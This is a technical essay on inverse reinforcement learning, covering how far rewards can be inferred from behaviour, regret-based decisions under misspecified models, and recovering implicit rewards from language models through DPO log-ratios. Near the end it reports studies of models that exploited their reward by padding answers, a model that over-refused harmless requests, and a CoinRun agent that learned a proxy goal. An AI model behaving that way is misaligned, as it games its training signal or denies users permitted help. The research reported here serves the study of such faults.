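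These simulations show how the centroid generalises, but they don't test whether the demonstrator would have wanted that behaviour. A demonstrator who moved right to reach a particular cell would want the opposite action once the directions were reversed. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers had considered $\log\pi$ as a reward, found that it could cause errors in new environments, and added assumptions to get a more transferable one. They justify using $\log\pi$ by arguing that it minimises average error when no such assumptions are available.

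When the agent plans without entropy bonuses, the logarithm may also make it go out of its way to avoid states where the demonstrator was indifferent between actions, although this indifference is no evidence that the states are bad. In a state where the demonstrator chose equally among four actions, the agent loses 1.39 in reward per step, whichever action it takes. In a state where the demonstrator took one action 97 per cent of the time, the agent loses only 0.03 if it takes that action. The Boltzmann-rational formula avoids the problem because the demonstrator's most likely action always scores zero.

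### A small advantage with high stakes

In the example, left beats right by 1.386 in the target environment under the reward $\log\pi$. If the analyst assumes $|\Delta|\le K$ and weights all values of $\Delta$ in that range equally, averaging gives the same result for every $K$, whereas the minimax regret policy moves towards choosing left and right with equal probability as $K$ grows. The table compares the two policies.

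| Limit $K$ | Always left: average regret | Always left: largest regret | Minimax regret policy: average regret | Minimax regret policy: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 8.61 | 2.45 | 4.90 |
| 100 | 24.31 | 98.61 | 25.00 | 49.99 |

With $K=2$, averaging looks attractive because it removes most of the average regret and raises the largest regret only slightly. With $K=100$, it lowers the average regret by less than 3 per cent and almost doubles the largest regret. The recommendation to go left is equally definite in both cases, so an analyst who looks only at the average reward can't tell how much could be lost.

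The advantage of 1.386 depends on the weights. Centring them on $\Delta=0$ assumes the demonstrator chose left because it likes left. If they are centred on $\Delta=2.77$, the average reward is given only for being in A, and right is better by 1.386. Both weightings fit the demonstrator's behaviour equally well. Knowledge of the demonstrator's goals in similar tasks could justify one of them, and averaging would then use information that minimax regret does not use. Without such knowledge, the average regret in the table reflects the analyst's own assumptions, and the demonstrator's true reward may lie anywhere within the limit.

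## Checking the assumption that links behaviour to reward

Minimax regret and average regret are both computed over a feasible set of rewards, so both can mislead if a wrong behaviour model excludes the true reward from that set.

Suppose again that the values of A and B differ by at most 1, and that the soft-optimal demonstrator goes left with probability 0.8. If the pessimist assumes a temperature of 1, going left is best in the target environment under every feasible reward, so it computes a worst-case regret of zero. But if the true temperature is 0.5, the demonstrator's preference for left is only half as strong, 0.69 instead of 1.39, and going right can be better in the target environment by up to 0.31. The pessimist still goes left and can lose that amount.

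We cannot detect this from the observed policy, because any policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward. Skalse and Abate note that the same is true of Boltzmann rationality. There is other evidence against both as models of people. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data simulated with the standard models.

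A second environment can refute soft optimality, but some wrong models survive even that test.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an analyst who doesn't know the behaviour model. In the paper, a planner is the rule that turns a reward into a policy, and it includes all of the demonstrator's skill and biases. The analyst knows the policy $\pi$ exactly and looks for a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ such that $p(R)=\pi$.

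Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the policy $\pi$, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is.

They then apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues. If any reward between −1 and 1 is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret any policy could have. To see why, compare a reward $R$ with its negative. Under $R$, a policy's regret is the best return minus its own. Under $-R$, the best and worst policies swap places, so its regret is its own return under $R$ minus the worst return under $R$. These two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst returns, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

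### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They describe three pairs that fit any policy that takes one action per state.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces $\pi$ | Zero everywhere |
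| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others |

Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits gives $\pi$, so a program for the pair becomes a program for $\pi$ with little extra code. A few more lines extend a program for $\pi$ into any of the three pairs. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than these three, although they give no information about what the demonstrator wants.

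Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its negative. If a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ fit the behaviour, so do $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying $p$. The second pair is more complex by only two minus signs. For example, a person who likes company acts the same way as a person who hates company but reliably chooses what they hate.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the three in the table. It would have to state the size of each human bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate and for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which choices are rational, and even one person's judgement varies between occasions.

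These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but they don't show that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. Human behaviour is very complex, and the shortest description of it might include what people want and how they plan. In that case, the three pairs built from the policy would be slightly longer than the reasonable one. The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could describe the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists every event, yet simplicity still seems to help physicists find real laws.

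Acting on someone's behalf requires the split into planner and reward, but predicting their behaviour doesn't. The objection also does little to address the reversed pair. Suppose the reversal takes five extra bits and each extra bit halves a pair's weight. The reversed pair is then 32 times less likely than the original, which would reassure someone who averages over rewards, but a pessimist still counts it in full.

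Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs assumptions that observation can't supply, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, which suggests that people share such assumptions.

### A demonstrator that seeks low reward

The example shows how much one extra behaviour model can matter. Suppose the analyst also admits a demonstrator that soft-minimises its reward, taking lower-value actions more often. This demonstrator goes left with probability 0.8 if left is worse than right by 1.39. Admitting this demonstrator adds the negative of every reward already in the feasible set. The values of A and B still differ by at most 1.

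| Demonstrators admitted | Advantage of left in the target environment | Chance of going left under minimax regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-maximiser only | 0.39 to 2.39 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft-maximiser or soft-minimiser | 0.39 to 2.39, or −2.39 to −0.39 | 0.5 | 1.19 |

The answer was certain before but is now 50/50, and the worst-case regret is exactly half of 2.39, the largest possible loss. Even in the original environment, the worst-case regret is now 0.69, compared with zero for the soft-maximiser alone.

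Observing the agent in more environments can't show whether it soft-maximises $r$ or soft-minimises $-r$, because the two behave identically under any dynamics. By contrast, observing the agent in the target environment was enough to tell whether it liked left or liked A.

An analyst who averages over the possible models can give the soft-minimiser a small weight $w$. If the difference in value between A and B averages zero, the average advantage of left is $(1-2w)\log 4$, so left is better whenever $w$ is below one half. A worst-case calculation ignores the size of the weight, so the pessimist has to either include the soft-minimiser or exclude it. It could be excluded by assuming, for example, that the demonstrator earns more under its own reward than it would by acting at random. Behaviour can't confirm this assumption, but many people would accept it.

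### Which errors leave the reward usable

Few demonstrators soft-minimise their reward. A more common worry is that the behavioural model is only roughly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) aimed to establish how accurate the model must be before the inferred reward can be trusted. Later work by Skalse and Abate gives exact conditions.

Let $f$ be the behaviour model the analyst assumes and $g$ the one the demonstrator follows. If the true reward is $R^*$, the analyst observes the policy $g(R^*)$ and recovers some reward $R_H$ with $f(R_H)=g(R^*)$. The error in the assumed model is tolerable if every such $R_H$ is good enough. Skalse and Abate consider two standards for "good enough" in the demonstrator's own environment. The first requires $R_H$ to have the same best policies as $R^*$, and the second requires it to rank all policies in the same order as $R^*$.

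| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if all actions have positive probability and the best ones are the most likely | A wrong temperature |
| Soft-optimal | No simple description | A wrong temperature |

The entry for Boltzmann rationality is encouraging because an analyst who assumes this model can find the best policies without knowing the exact pattern of the demonstrator's mistakes. The analyst treats the most frequent action in each state as the best one, which works provided that mistakes are less common than the right choice. A demonstrator who makes the same mistake most of the time breaks this condition. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated suboptimal actions mislead inference based on noisy rationality, because they look like a preference.

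A wrong temperature only rescales the recovered reward, which does no harm in the original environment. In the target environment, it can cause the loss of 0.31 calculated above, because the best choice there depends on how large the preference for left is relative to the unknown difference between A and B.

For all three models in the table, any error in the dynamics or the discount factor, however small, fails both standards. The only exception is that a wrong discount factor doesn't matter if actions never affect the next state.

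### How large the damage can be

Even if the recovered ranking of policies isn't exactly right, the error might be minor. Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of the error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* using a distance between rewards called STARC. Euclidean distance is unsuitable because multiplying a reward by a thousand can move it far away without changing how it ranks policies, and negating a tiny reward reverses the ranking but barely moves the reward.

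To compute the STARC distance between two rewards, the analyst first uses potential shaping and redistribution to find the equivalent of each reward with the smallest Euclidean length. The analyst then rescales both to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. The result is $\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the rescaled rewards. It is 0 for identical rankings, about 0.71 for rescaled rewards at right angles and 1 for opposite rankings.

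Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed dynamics or discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee can put the recovered reward closer than a distance of 0.5 to the true reward, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. In the proof, two rewards that produce the same policy in one environment can be almost opposite in another, so a single recovered reward must be far from at least one of them.

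How serious this is depends on the rewards that cause it. As before, let $y$ be the payment for left minus the payment for right, and let $z$ be the reward per step in A minus the reward per step in B. An analyst who assumes a temperature of 1, a discount factor of 0.5 and certain outcomes infers that $y+z=1.39$. The next table gives the true value of $y+z$ when one of these assumptions is wrong. Left is the better action under the assumed dynamics and discount factor if $y+z$ is positive.

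| What is actually true | True value of $y+z$ | When right is actually better |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature is 2 | 2.77 | Never |
| Each action leads to the other state 1 per cent of the time | $1.39+0.02z$ | If $z$ is below −69 |
| The discount factor is 0.51 | $1.39-0.041z$ | If $z$ is above 34 |
| The demonstrator soft-minimises | −1.39 | Always |

If all four rewards lie between −1 and 1, $z$ is at most 2 in size, so the error in the dynamics changes $y+z$ by at most 0.04 and the error in the discount factor changes it by at most 0.08. Limiting the rewards therefore protects the analyst from small errors of these two kinds, as it does from small changes to the target environment, but not from the soft-minimiser.

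Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the policy can lead to the largest possible STARC distance, under any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward. A demonstrator who goes left with probability 0.501 has a preference of 0.004 for left, and one who goes left with probability 0.499 has an equal preference for right. Under STARC, the two rewards can be exact opposites. But mistaking one for the other causes a regret of only 0.004 in the original environment, so this result is less alarming for a pessimist who measures regret. Skalse and Abate expect such tiny rewards to be unlikely and suggest setting a minimum size for them.

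These theorems describe the worst possible errors, which may be rare in practice. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behaviour models led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the models improved. They also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that a wrong assumption about which options the demonstrator had can be catastrophic.

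### Demonstrators whose preferences shift over time

All the models so far discount exponentially, so each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of $1/(1+kt)$ after $t$ steps, describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies what an observer can learn from a demonstrator who discounts this way.

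In Skalse and Abate's example, someone can buy a gym membership (reward $-1$), then exercise (reward $-16$), and then enjoy the benefit (reward $30$). Going home at any point gives a reward of $0$. With $k=1$, the plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$ at the start. After the person buys the membership, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so going home now looks better. They distinguish three ways of dealing with this reversal.

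| Type of demonstrator | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keeps to its first plan | Buys the membership and exercises |
| Naïve | Makes a new plan at each step without expecting to change its mind | Buys the membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its own later choices | Goes home at once |

One reward produces three different behaviours. An analyst watching the naïve demonstrator might know that going home gives zero reward and assume that the demonstrator is optimal with exponential discounting. The analyst would then infer that buying the membership is worth at least 0 in itself, but its true value is −1.

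The problem remains even when the analyst knows the discount function and the type of demonstrator. Skalse and Abate analyse noisy versions of all three types in environments where every run ends within a fixed number of steps. Suppose the analyst wants the policy that is best under exponential discounting with factor $\gamma$. For every reward, there is another that leads to the same observed behaviour but has different best policies under $\gamma$. This holds in almost any such environment, unless the demonstrator's weight on the next step, relative to the present one, equals $\gamma$.

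In the gym example this relative weight is one half, so the theorem doesn't cover a $\gamma$ of 0.5. A second theorem shows that if there are enough states, the problem arises for this $\gamma$ too in some environments. An analyst who wants to help a hyperbolic discounter act consistently therefore can't assume that the original environment is safe, although it is for an exponential discounter. Skalse and Abate leave open how much damage a wrongly assumed discount function would add.

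### Allowing for mistakes

An analyst who doubts the behaviour model can widen the feasible set of rewards. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Ratliff and colleagues first dealt explicitly with suboptimal demonstrators in 2006, by adding slack variables that let other policies outperform the observed one by a small margin. A pessimist can also widen the set by keeping every reward under which the demonstrator's regret is at most $t$, a limit like the threshold used earlier to test rewards.

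For the demonstrator who always goes left, the condition $y+z\ge 0$ becomes $y+z\ge -t$. With all rewards between −1 and 1, the minimax regret grows as follows.

| Slack $t$ | Minimax regret in the original environment | Minimax regret if each action leads to the other state 10 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

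A slack of 4 allows every reward in the box, so the regrets in the last row are the same as without any demonstration. In the target environment, where the destinations swap completely, the regret is 2 for every value of $t$, because the demonstration was already no use there.

We can't determine the right slack from the demonstrator's behaviour alone, because the demonstrator's regret depends on the unknown reward. An analyst might instead give the demonstrator tasks with known rewards and measure its regret there, but would then have to assume that it makes similar mistakes in other tasks.

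Slack works best when mistakes are rare or lower the return only slightly. If the analyst measures returns in the gym example with a discount factor of 0.9, exercising is worth 8.9, going home at once is worth 0, and buying the membership and then going home is worth −1. The naïve demonstrator picks the last plan, which is the worst of the three. To keep the true reward in the set, the analyst has to allow a regret of 9.9, and with that slack the demonstration excludes no reward whose returns span 9.9 or less. A model of the bias would preserve more information, but only if the model is correct.

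The analyst can also check how wrong the model would have to be to change the recommendation. In the soft-optimal example, where the values of A and B differ by at most 1, left remains the best action in the target environment at any temperature above 0.72. If the analyst can't rule out lower temperatures and allows anything from 0.5 to 2, the minimax regret policy goes left with probability 0.92 and has a worst-case regret of 0.28. If the analyst instead fixes the temperature at 1, the computed regret falls to zero, but the loss of 0.31 is still possible.

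## Recovering rewards from trained networks and language models

A language model is a trained network, so an engineer can read its action probabilities directly. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. The dynamics are therefore deterministic and known, and only the reward is missing, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out.

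If the network is soft-optimal and the engineer knows its temperature, the probabilities it assigns to responses determine how much more reward one response to a prompt earns than another. They don't determine how rewards compare between prompts, or how the reward of a response divides among its tokens. These gaps are harmless while the model only writes text, but matter once it uses tools or deals with other agents.

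### From tokens to whole responses

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_H$ the tokens of the response $y$, and $s_t$ the text after $t$ tokens, so that $s_0=x$. Responses end after finitely many tokens, and developers usually don't discount. The formula for the rewards consistent with a soft-optimal policy then becomes

$$r(s_{t-1},y_t)=\lambda\log\pi(y_t\mid s_{t-1})+v(s_{t-1})-v(s_t),$$

where $v$ is any function of texts that is zero once the response has ended. (The earlier proof needed a discount factor below 1. Here we can work backwards from the end of each response instead.)

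When we add up the rewards of all the tokens, the intermediate values cancel, as in potential shaping, and only the value of the prompt remains:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}r(s_{t-1},y_t)=\lambda\log\pi(y\mid x)+v(x).$$

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, derive the same formula and call the result the endogenous reward of a language model.

Suppose a model with a temperature of 1 answers an invitation with "Thanks!" 40 per cent of the time, "Thanks." 40 per cent and "No." 20 per cent, with the punctuation mark as a separate token. The reward for "Thanks!" is then $\log 2\approx 0.69$ higher than the reward for "No." But "Thanks" is four times as likely as "No" as the first token, which gives it an advantage of $\log 4\approx 1.39$. The extra 0.69 is the entropy bonus for choosing between two equally good endings.

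Wording therefore affects the recovered reward. If a model gives one answer half the time, always in the same words, and another answer the other half, in ten equally likely phrasings, the recovered reward is 2.30 higher for the single phrasing than for any of the ten. An engineer who looks for the response with the highest reward will find the first answer, although the model gives both equally often.

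### Rewards relative to a reference model

Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually start from an existing model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalise the new one for moving away from it. The network maximises expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat this as the usual entropy problem with $\lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ added to the reward of each token. Subtracting that addition at the end gives

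$$\text{reward of }y=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+v(x).$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used training method, relies on this formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. DPO converts the difference between the two responses' log-ratios into a probability that people prefer the first response, and adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the data. The unknown $v(x)$ cancels in the difference because both responses answer the same prompt. Anyone with both models can calculate the trained network's implicit reward.

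Only differences in this reward are meaningful. When Rafailov and colleagues applied DPO to a model already fine-tuned on good responses, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell, while the gap between them grew. They explain that the log-ratio, averaged over the reference model's responses, starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the trained model differs from the reference model.

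The choice between $\log\pi$ and the log-ratio can reverse a comparison. The table adds a reference model to the example.

| Response | Trained model | Reference model | $\log\pi$ | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks!" | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.92 | −0.41 |
| "Thanks." | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.92 | 0.29 |
| "No." | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.61 | 0.69 |

The reward $\log\pi$ is 0.69 higher for "Thanks!" than for "No." The log-ratio is 1.10 higher for "No." than for "Thanks!", because the last stage of training doubled the probability of "No." $\log\pi$ describes everything the network has learned, while the log-ratio describes only what changed after the reference model. An engineer who has the finished network but not the reference model can calculate only $\log\pi$.

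### What the probabilities leave open

| Question | Do the probabilities determine the answer? |
|---|---|
| Which of two responses to the same prompt earns more? | Yes |
| How much more does it earn? | Only if the temperature is known |
| Which of two responses to different prompts earns more? | No |
| How much does a single token earn? | No |

All four answers assume soft optimality and a known reference model, if there is one.

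The credit for a single token is arbitrary because $v$ can take any value in the middle of a response. If $v$ is zero after "Thanks", that token gets −0.22 and the exclamation mark gets −0.69. If $v$ is 10 there, they get −10.22 and 9.31. The total for "Thanks!" is −0.92 in both cases.

Li and colleagues choose $v$ by treating the network's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, as action values. But adding 10 to every logit after "Thanks" changes no probability, as Rafailov and colleagues note, so the probabilities don't determine $v$ either. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) removes the value term and uses log-probabilities relative to a baseline as token rewards. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses the freedom to choose $v$ for training. It builds a potential from the predicted length of the remaining text, which gives the model feedback at every token without changing the task. The guarantee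 that the task stays the same doesn't apply directly if the potential changes during training.

A token's advantage is one kind of credit that does have a definite answer, and the token's log-ratio measures it. The log-ratio doesn't locate the reward, which could arrive at that token or only at the end. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters changed at the wrong words and barely elsewhere. This evidence is qualitative, from a handful of summaries inspected by eye.

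Comparisons between responses can also be wrong if the token probabilities are slightly off, because the errors add up along a response. Li and colleagues assume that every token's log-probability is within $\varepsilon$ of a soft-optimal expert's. The predicted chance that one response beats another is then off by at most $\lambda H\varepsilon/2$, where $\lambda$ is the temperature and $H$ is the number of tokens. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 0.5 at 100 tokens. At 200 tokens it is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The theorem covers only responses to the same prompt.

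### Tools and other agents

As long as a model only writes text, adding a token always leads to the same next state, and nobody can change these dynamics. A tool adds text that the model didn't write. If a tool replies $o$ with probability $T(o\mid s,a)$ after the model completes a command with token $a$, the feasible rewards become

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\sum_{o}T(o\mid s,a)\,v(s,a,o).$$

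The formula deducts the average value of the possible replies, but the run continues from the value of the actual reply, so the two no longer cancel in every run. They still cancel on average as long as the tool behaves as it did when the engineer recovered the reward. If the tool's replies change, each use of it adds the same correction to the average total as any other change in the dynamics would, and that correction depends on the unknown $v$.

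For example, suppose an assistant saves files by writing the number of a folder. Folder 1 is private and folder 2 is public, and the assistant writes "1" with probability 0.8. At a temperature of 1, this is consistent with a reward of 1.39 either for writing "1" or for keeping the file private. If an administrator then swaps the numbers, an assistant that knows about the swap still writes "1" with probability 0.8 under the first reward, but only 0.2 under the second. This is the same choice as between $r_{\text{left}}$ and $r_{\text{A}}$, in a setting where software updates routinely change the dynamics.

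The problem is slightly worse with text because the state is the whole text. A confirmation that folder 1 is public creates a state that never occurred before the swap, so no earlier probability limits that state's value.

With text, the engineer can address this by describing the swap in the prompt and reading the new probabilities, which amounts to observing the demonstrator in a second environment. This works only if the network takes the description into account. The engineer also has to assume that the reward doesn't depend on the description itself, because a new prompt is a new state with its own free value.

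Other agents have the same effect as tools, because replies from a user or another model are part of the dynamics. Updating one model in a group therefore changes the dynamics for the others. Rafailov and colleagues suggest applying DPO to conversations and to agents that browse the web, but they derive their formula for deterministic dynamics. When replies are random, part of the difference in reward between two runs is due to luck, and the log-ratio doesn't include that part.

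### Attempts to recover known rewards

Researchers can check a recovered reward by training a language model on a reward they know, hiding that reward from the recovery method, and then comparing the two rewards.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a linear score on a model's internal features so that non-toxic text scored higher than toxic text. On 500 held-out sentences, the score was right 84 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. They fitted the score on 1,500 sentences from a labelled dataset, so some of this accuracy may come from the labels rather than the models' behaviour.

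They also trained models on the recovered scores. The smaller model's rate of toxic continuations fell from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent under the original reward. The original reward had lowered the larger model's rate only from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent, so reaching 22.3 per cent with the recovered score is weak evidence that the score works well.

Each of the 60 fitting passes produced a score for the smaller model. Eight of these scores classified sentences about equally well, but some penalised toxic text heavily while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because a practitioner can pick the score that suits the task. But eight scores from one fitting run are only a few points in the feasible set, and a worst-case decision depends on the set's extremes.

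Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, compute a probability distribution over rewards by comparing a model's responses before and after training. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features. For toxicity, the recovered reward is higher for the trained model's response in 75 per cent of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model and 77 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model. For helpfulness, it is higher in about 73 per cent of pairs with either model.

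The distribution narrows as they add data in five rounds, and they interpret this as falling ambiguity. Two of their choices make it look narrower than the evidence warrants. First, they assume the reward depends only on the response and not on the prompt, which excludes the free term $v(x)$. Second, they approximate the distribution by one in which all the weights are independent. Suppose the data fix the sum of two weights to within 0.03 but give no information about their difference. If each weight has a standard deviation of 1 beforehand, exact updating leaves each with 0.71. The best approximation with independent weights gives each 0.03, even though the data leave their difference undetermined.

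Bou and colleagues use the remaining uncertainty about the reward to flag unfamiliar inputs. When they inserted irrelevant marker words into prompts, the variance of the reward separated marked from unmarked cases with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. A toxicity classifier scored below 0.6. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between this variance and a response's distance from the training data. The high correlation is unsurprising because the variance is a weighted sum of squared features, measured from the training average, and so grows with distance almost by construction.

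In their retraining test, the average reward after the first round failed when a model was trained on it, although it had looked reasonable on existing text. The model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". From the second round onwards, the responses were coherent, and toxicity on held-out prompts fell about as much as under the original reward.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested recovery in *IR³* with five known reward models and a 7-billion-parameter language model. They trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contained four baseline responses. The network's score estimates the log-ratio, up to a term that depends on the prompt. The rank correlation between the recovered and known rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. When the team trained new models on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred their responses to those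 of the original models in 45.8 to 49.2 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

| Work | One reward or a set | Test on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | One | Searching for likely summaries on 256 held-out posts |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | One at a time, with eight compared | Held-out and altered sentences, retraining |
| Li and colleagues | One | Comparison with trained reward models and with language models as judges |
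| Bou and colleagues | A distribution over linear rewards | Inserted markers, retraining on held-out prompts |
| Beigi and colleagues | One | Ranking of responses, retraining |

None of them computes the feasible set. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit the same policy, but argue that they only need one that explains how training changed the behaviour, even if it isn't the exact training reward. This is reasonable for auditing single responses, but a worst-case decision would also require the other rewards that explain the change.

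Agreement with the training reward is an ambiguous measure of success. In the CoinRun experiments, the agents' behaviour fitted "move right" better than the reward for reaching the coin. If a language model had learned a similar proxy, the reward recovered by an accurate method would have to differ from the training reward on the inputs where the proxy does.

### A description of goals or a copy of the policy

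A sceptic can object that a network need not optimise any reward outside its training data, in which case $\log\pi$ merely restates what the network does. The sceptic can point out that any policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward, and Rafailov and colleagues add that a language model's reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. *LC-ERD* (2026) gives a proof of the same kind, which establishes that predicting the next token and fitting soft action values are the same optimisation problem. The paper draws the bolder conclusion that pretraining builds an implicit reward for the logical consistency of the data, but the proof does not support this, because it would apply equally to a model trained on text full of contradictions.

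Optimising the endogenous reward adds no information about goals either, since it reproduces the original network or, without the entropy bonus, gives the most likely response to each prompt. Li and colleagues prove that such training improves the bound on a model's shortfall from quadratic to linear in response length. They also report that the endogenous reward can outperform reward models trained on human preferences. Both results concern the quality of responses, and a model can judge responses well without having the goal of producing the ones it rates highly.

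The engineer can extract several rewards from one network. Li and colleagues point out that one can ask a model whether an answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward, which is a special case of their formula with a different prompt. This reward may not rank answers in the same order as the model's probability of writing them.

How the log-ratio behaves on new text also supports the sceptic, because a reward that depends heavily on wording is a poor description of a goal that concerns meaning. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training six language models on the same preference data, one using the log-ratio as the reward and the other using a linear score on the model's internal features. The log-ratio was less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, though it did as well or better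 on mathematics and code. The paper's analysis shows that raising the log-ratio of one response can leave that of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it.

A recovered reward can also contain information that doesn't show up in the network's output. Razin and colleagues trained a model to tell whether a list of points in a graph forms a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point once. Its log-ratio was higher for the correct route than the incorrect one in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, yet the model never produced a correct route. The log-ratio measures how far training raised the probability of a response, so a response can become seven times as likely and still be too rare to appear in samples.

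A recovered reward can also be much simpler than the policy. Beigi and colleagues broke theirs down into features and looked for those unusually active in examples where a model had exploited its reward. For a model that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding. They also retrained a model that refused too much, with a penalty on the suspect features. Its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. A copy of the policy wouldn't have shown which features to penalise. But the method needs a few hundred labelled examples of the fault, so it is better for explaining known problems than for finding new ones.

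*rePIRL* (2026) gives another practical reason to recover a reward. Developers can combine it with other rewards, for example by adding a penalty for long chains of reasoning. Because the recovered reward's scale is unknown, a penalty of 0.1 per step may be negligible or dominant, depending on the temperature the developers assumed.

The two views imply different results in new situations. If the reward only restates the policy, training on it should do no better than imitation. In Beigi and colleagues' tests, a model that imitated the trained model's responses won 38.5 per cent of comparisons against the trained model, and one trained on the recovered reward won 48.1 per cent. But a model trained with DPO, which fits the log-ratio directly without building a separate reward, won 49.6 per cent, so the advantage over imitation may come from contrasting the trained model with its baseline.

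Changing the dynamics would be a sharper test. In the folder example, an engineer could recover a reward before the swap, tell the assistant about the swap and read its new probabilities. A reward for privacy predicts a probability of 0.2 for writing "1", whereas $\log\pi$ predicts 0.8. Joselowitz, Bou, Beigi and their colleagues tested single responses to text prompts, where each token still led to the same next state, so their results can't distinguish these predictions.
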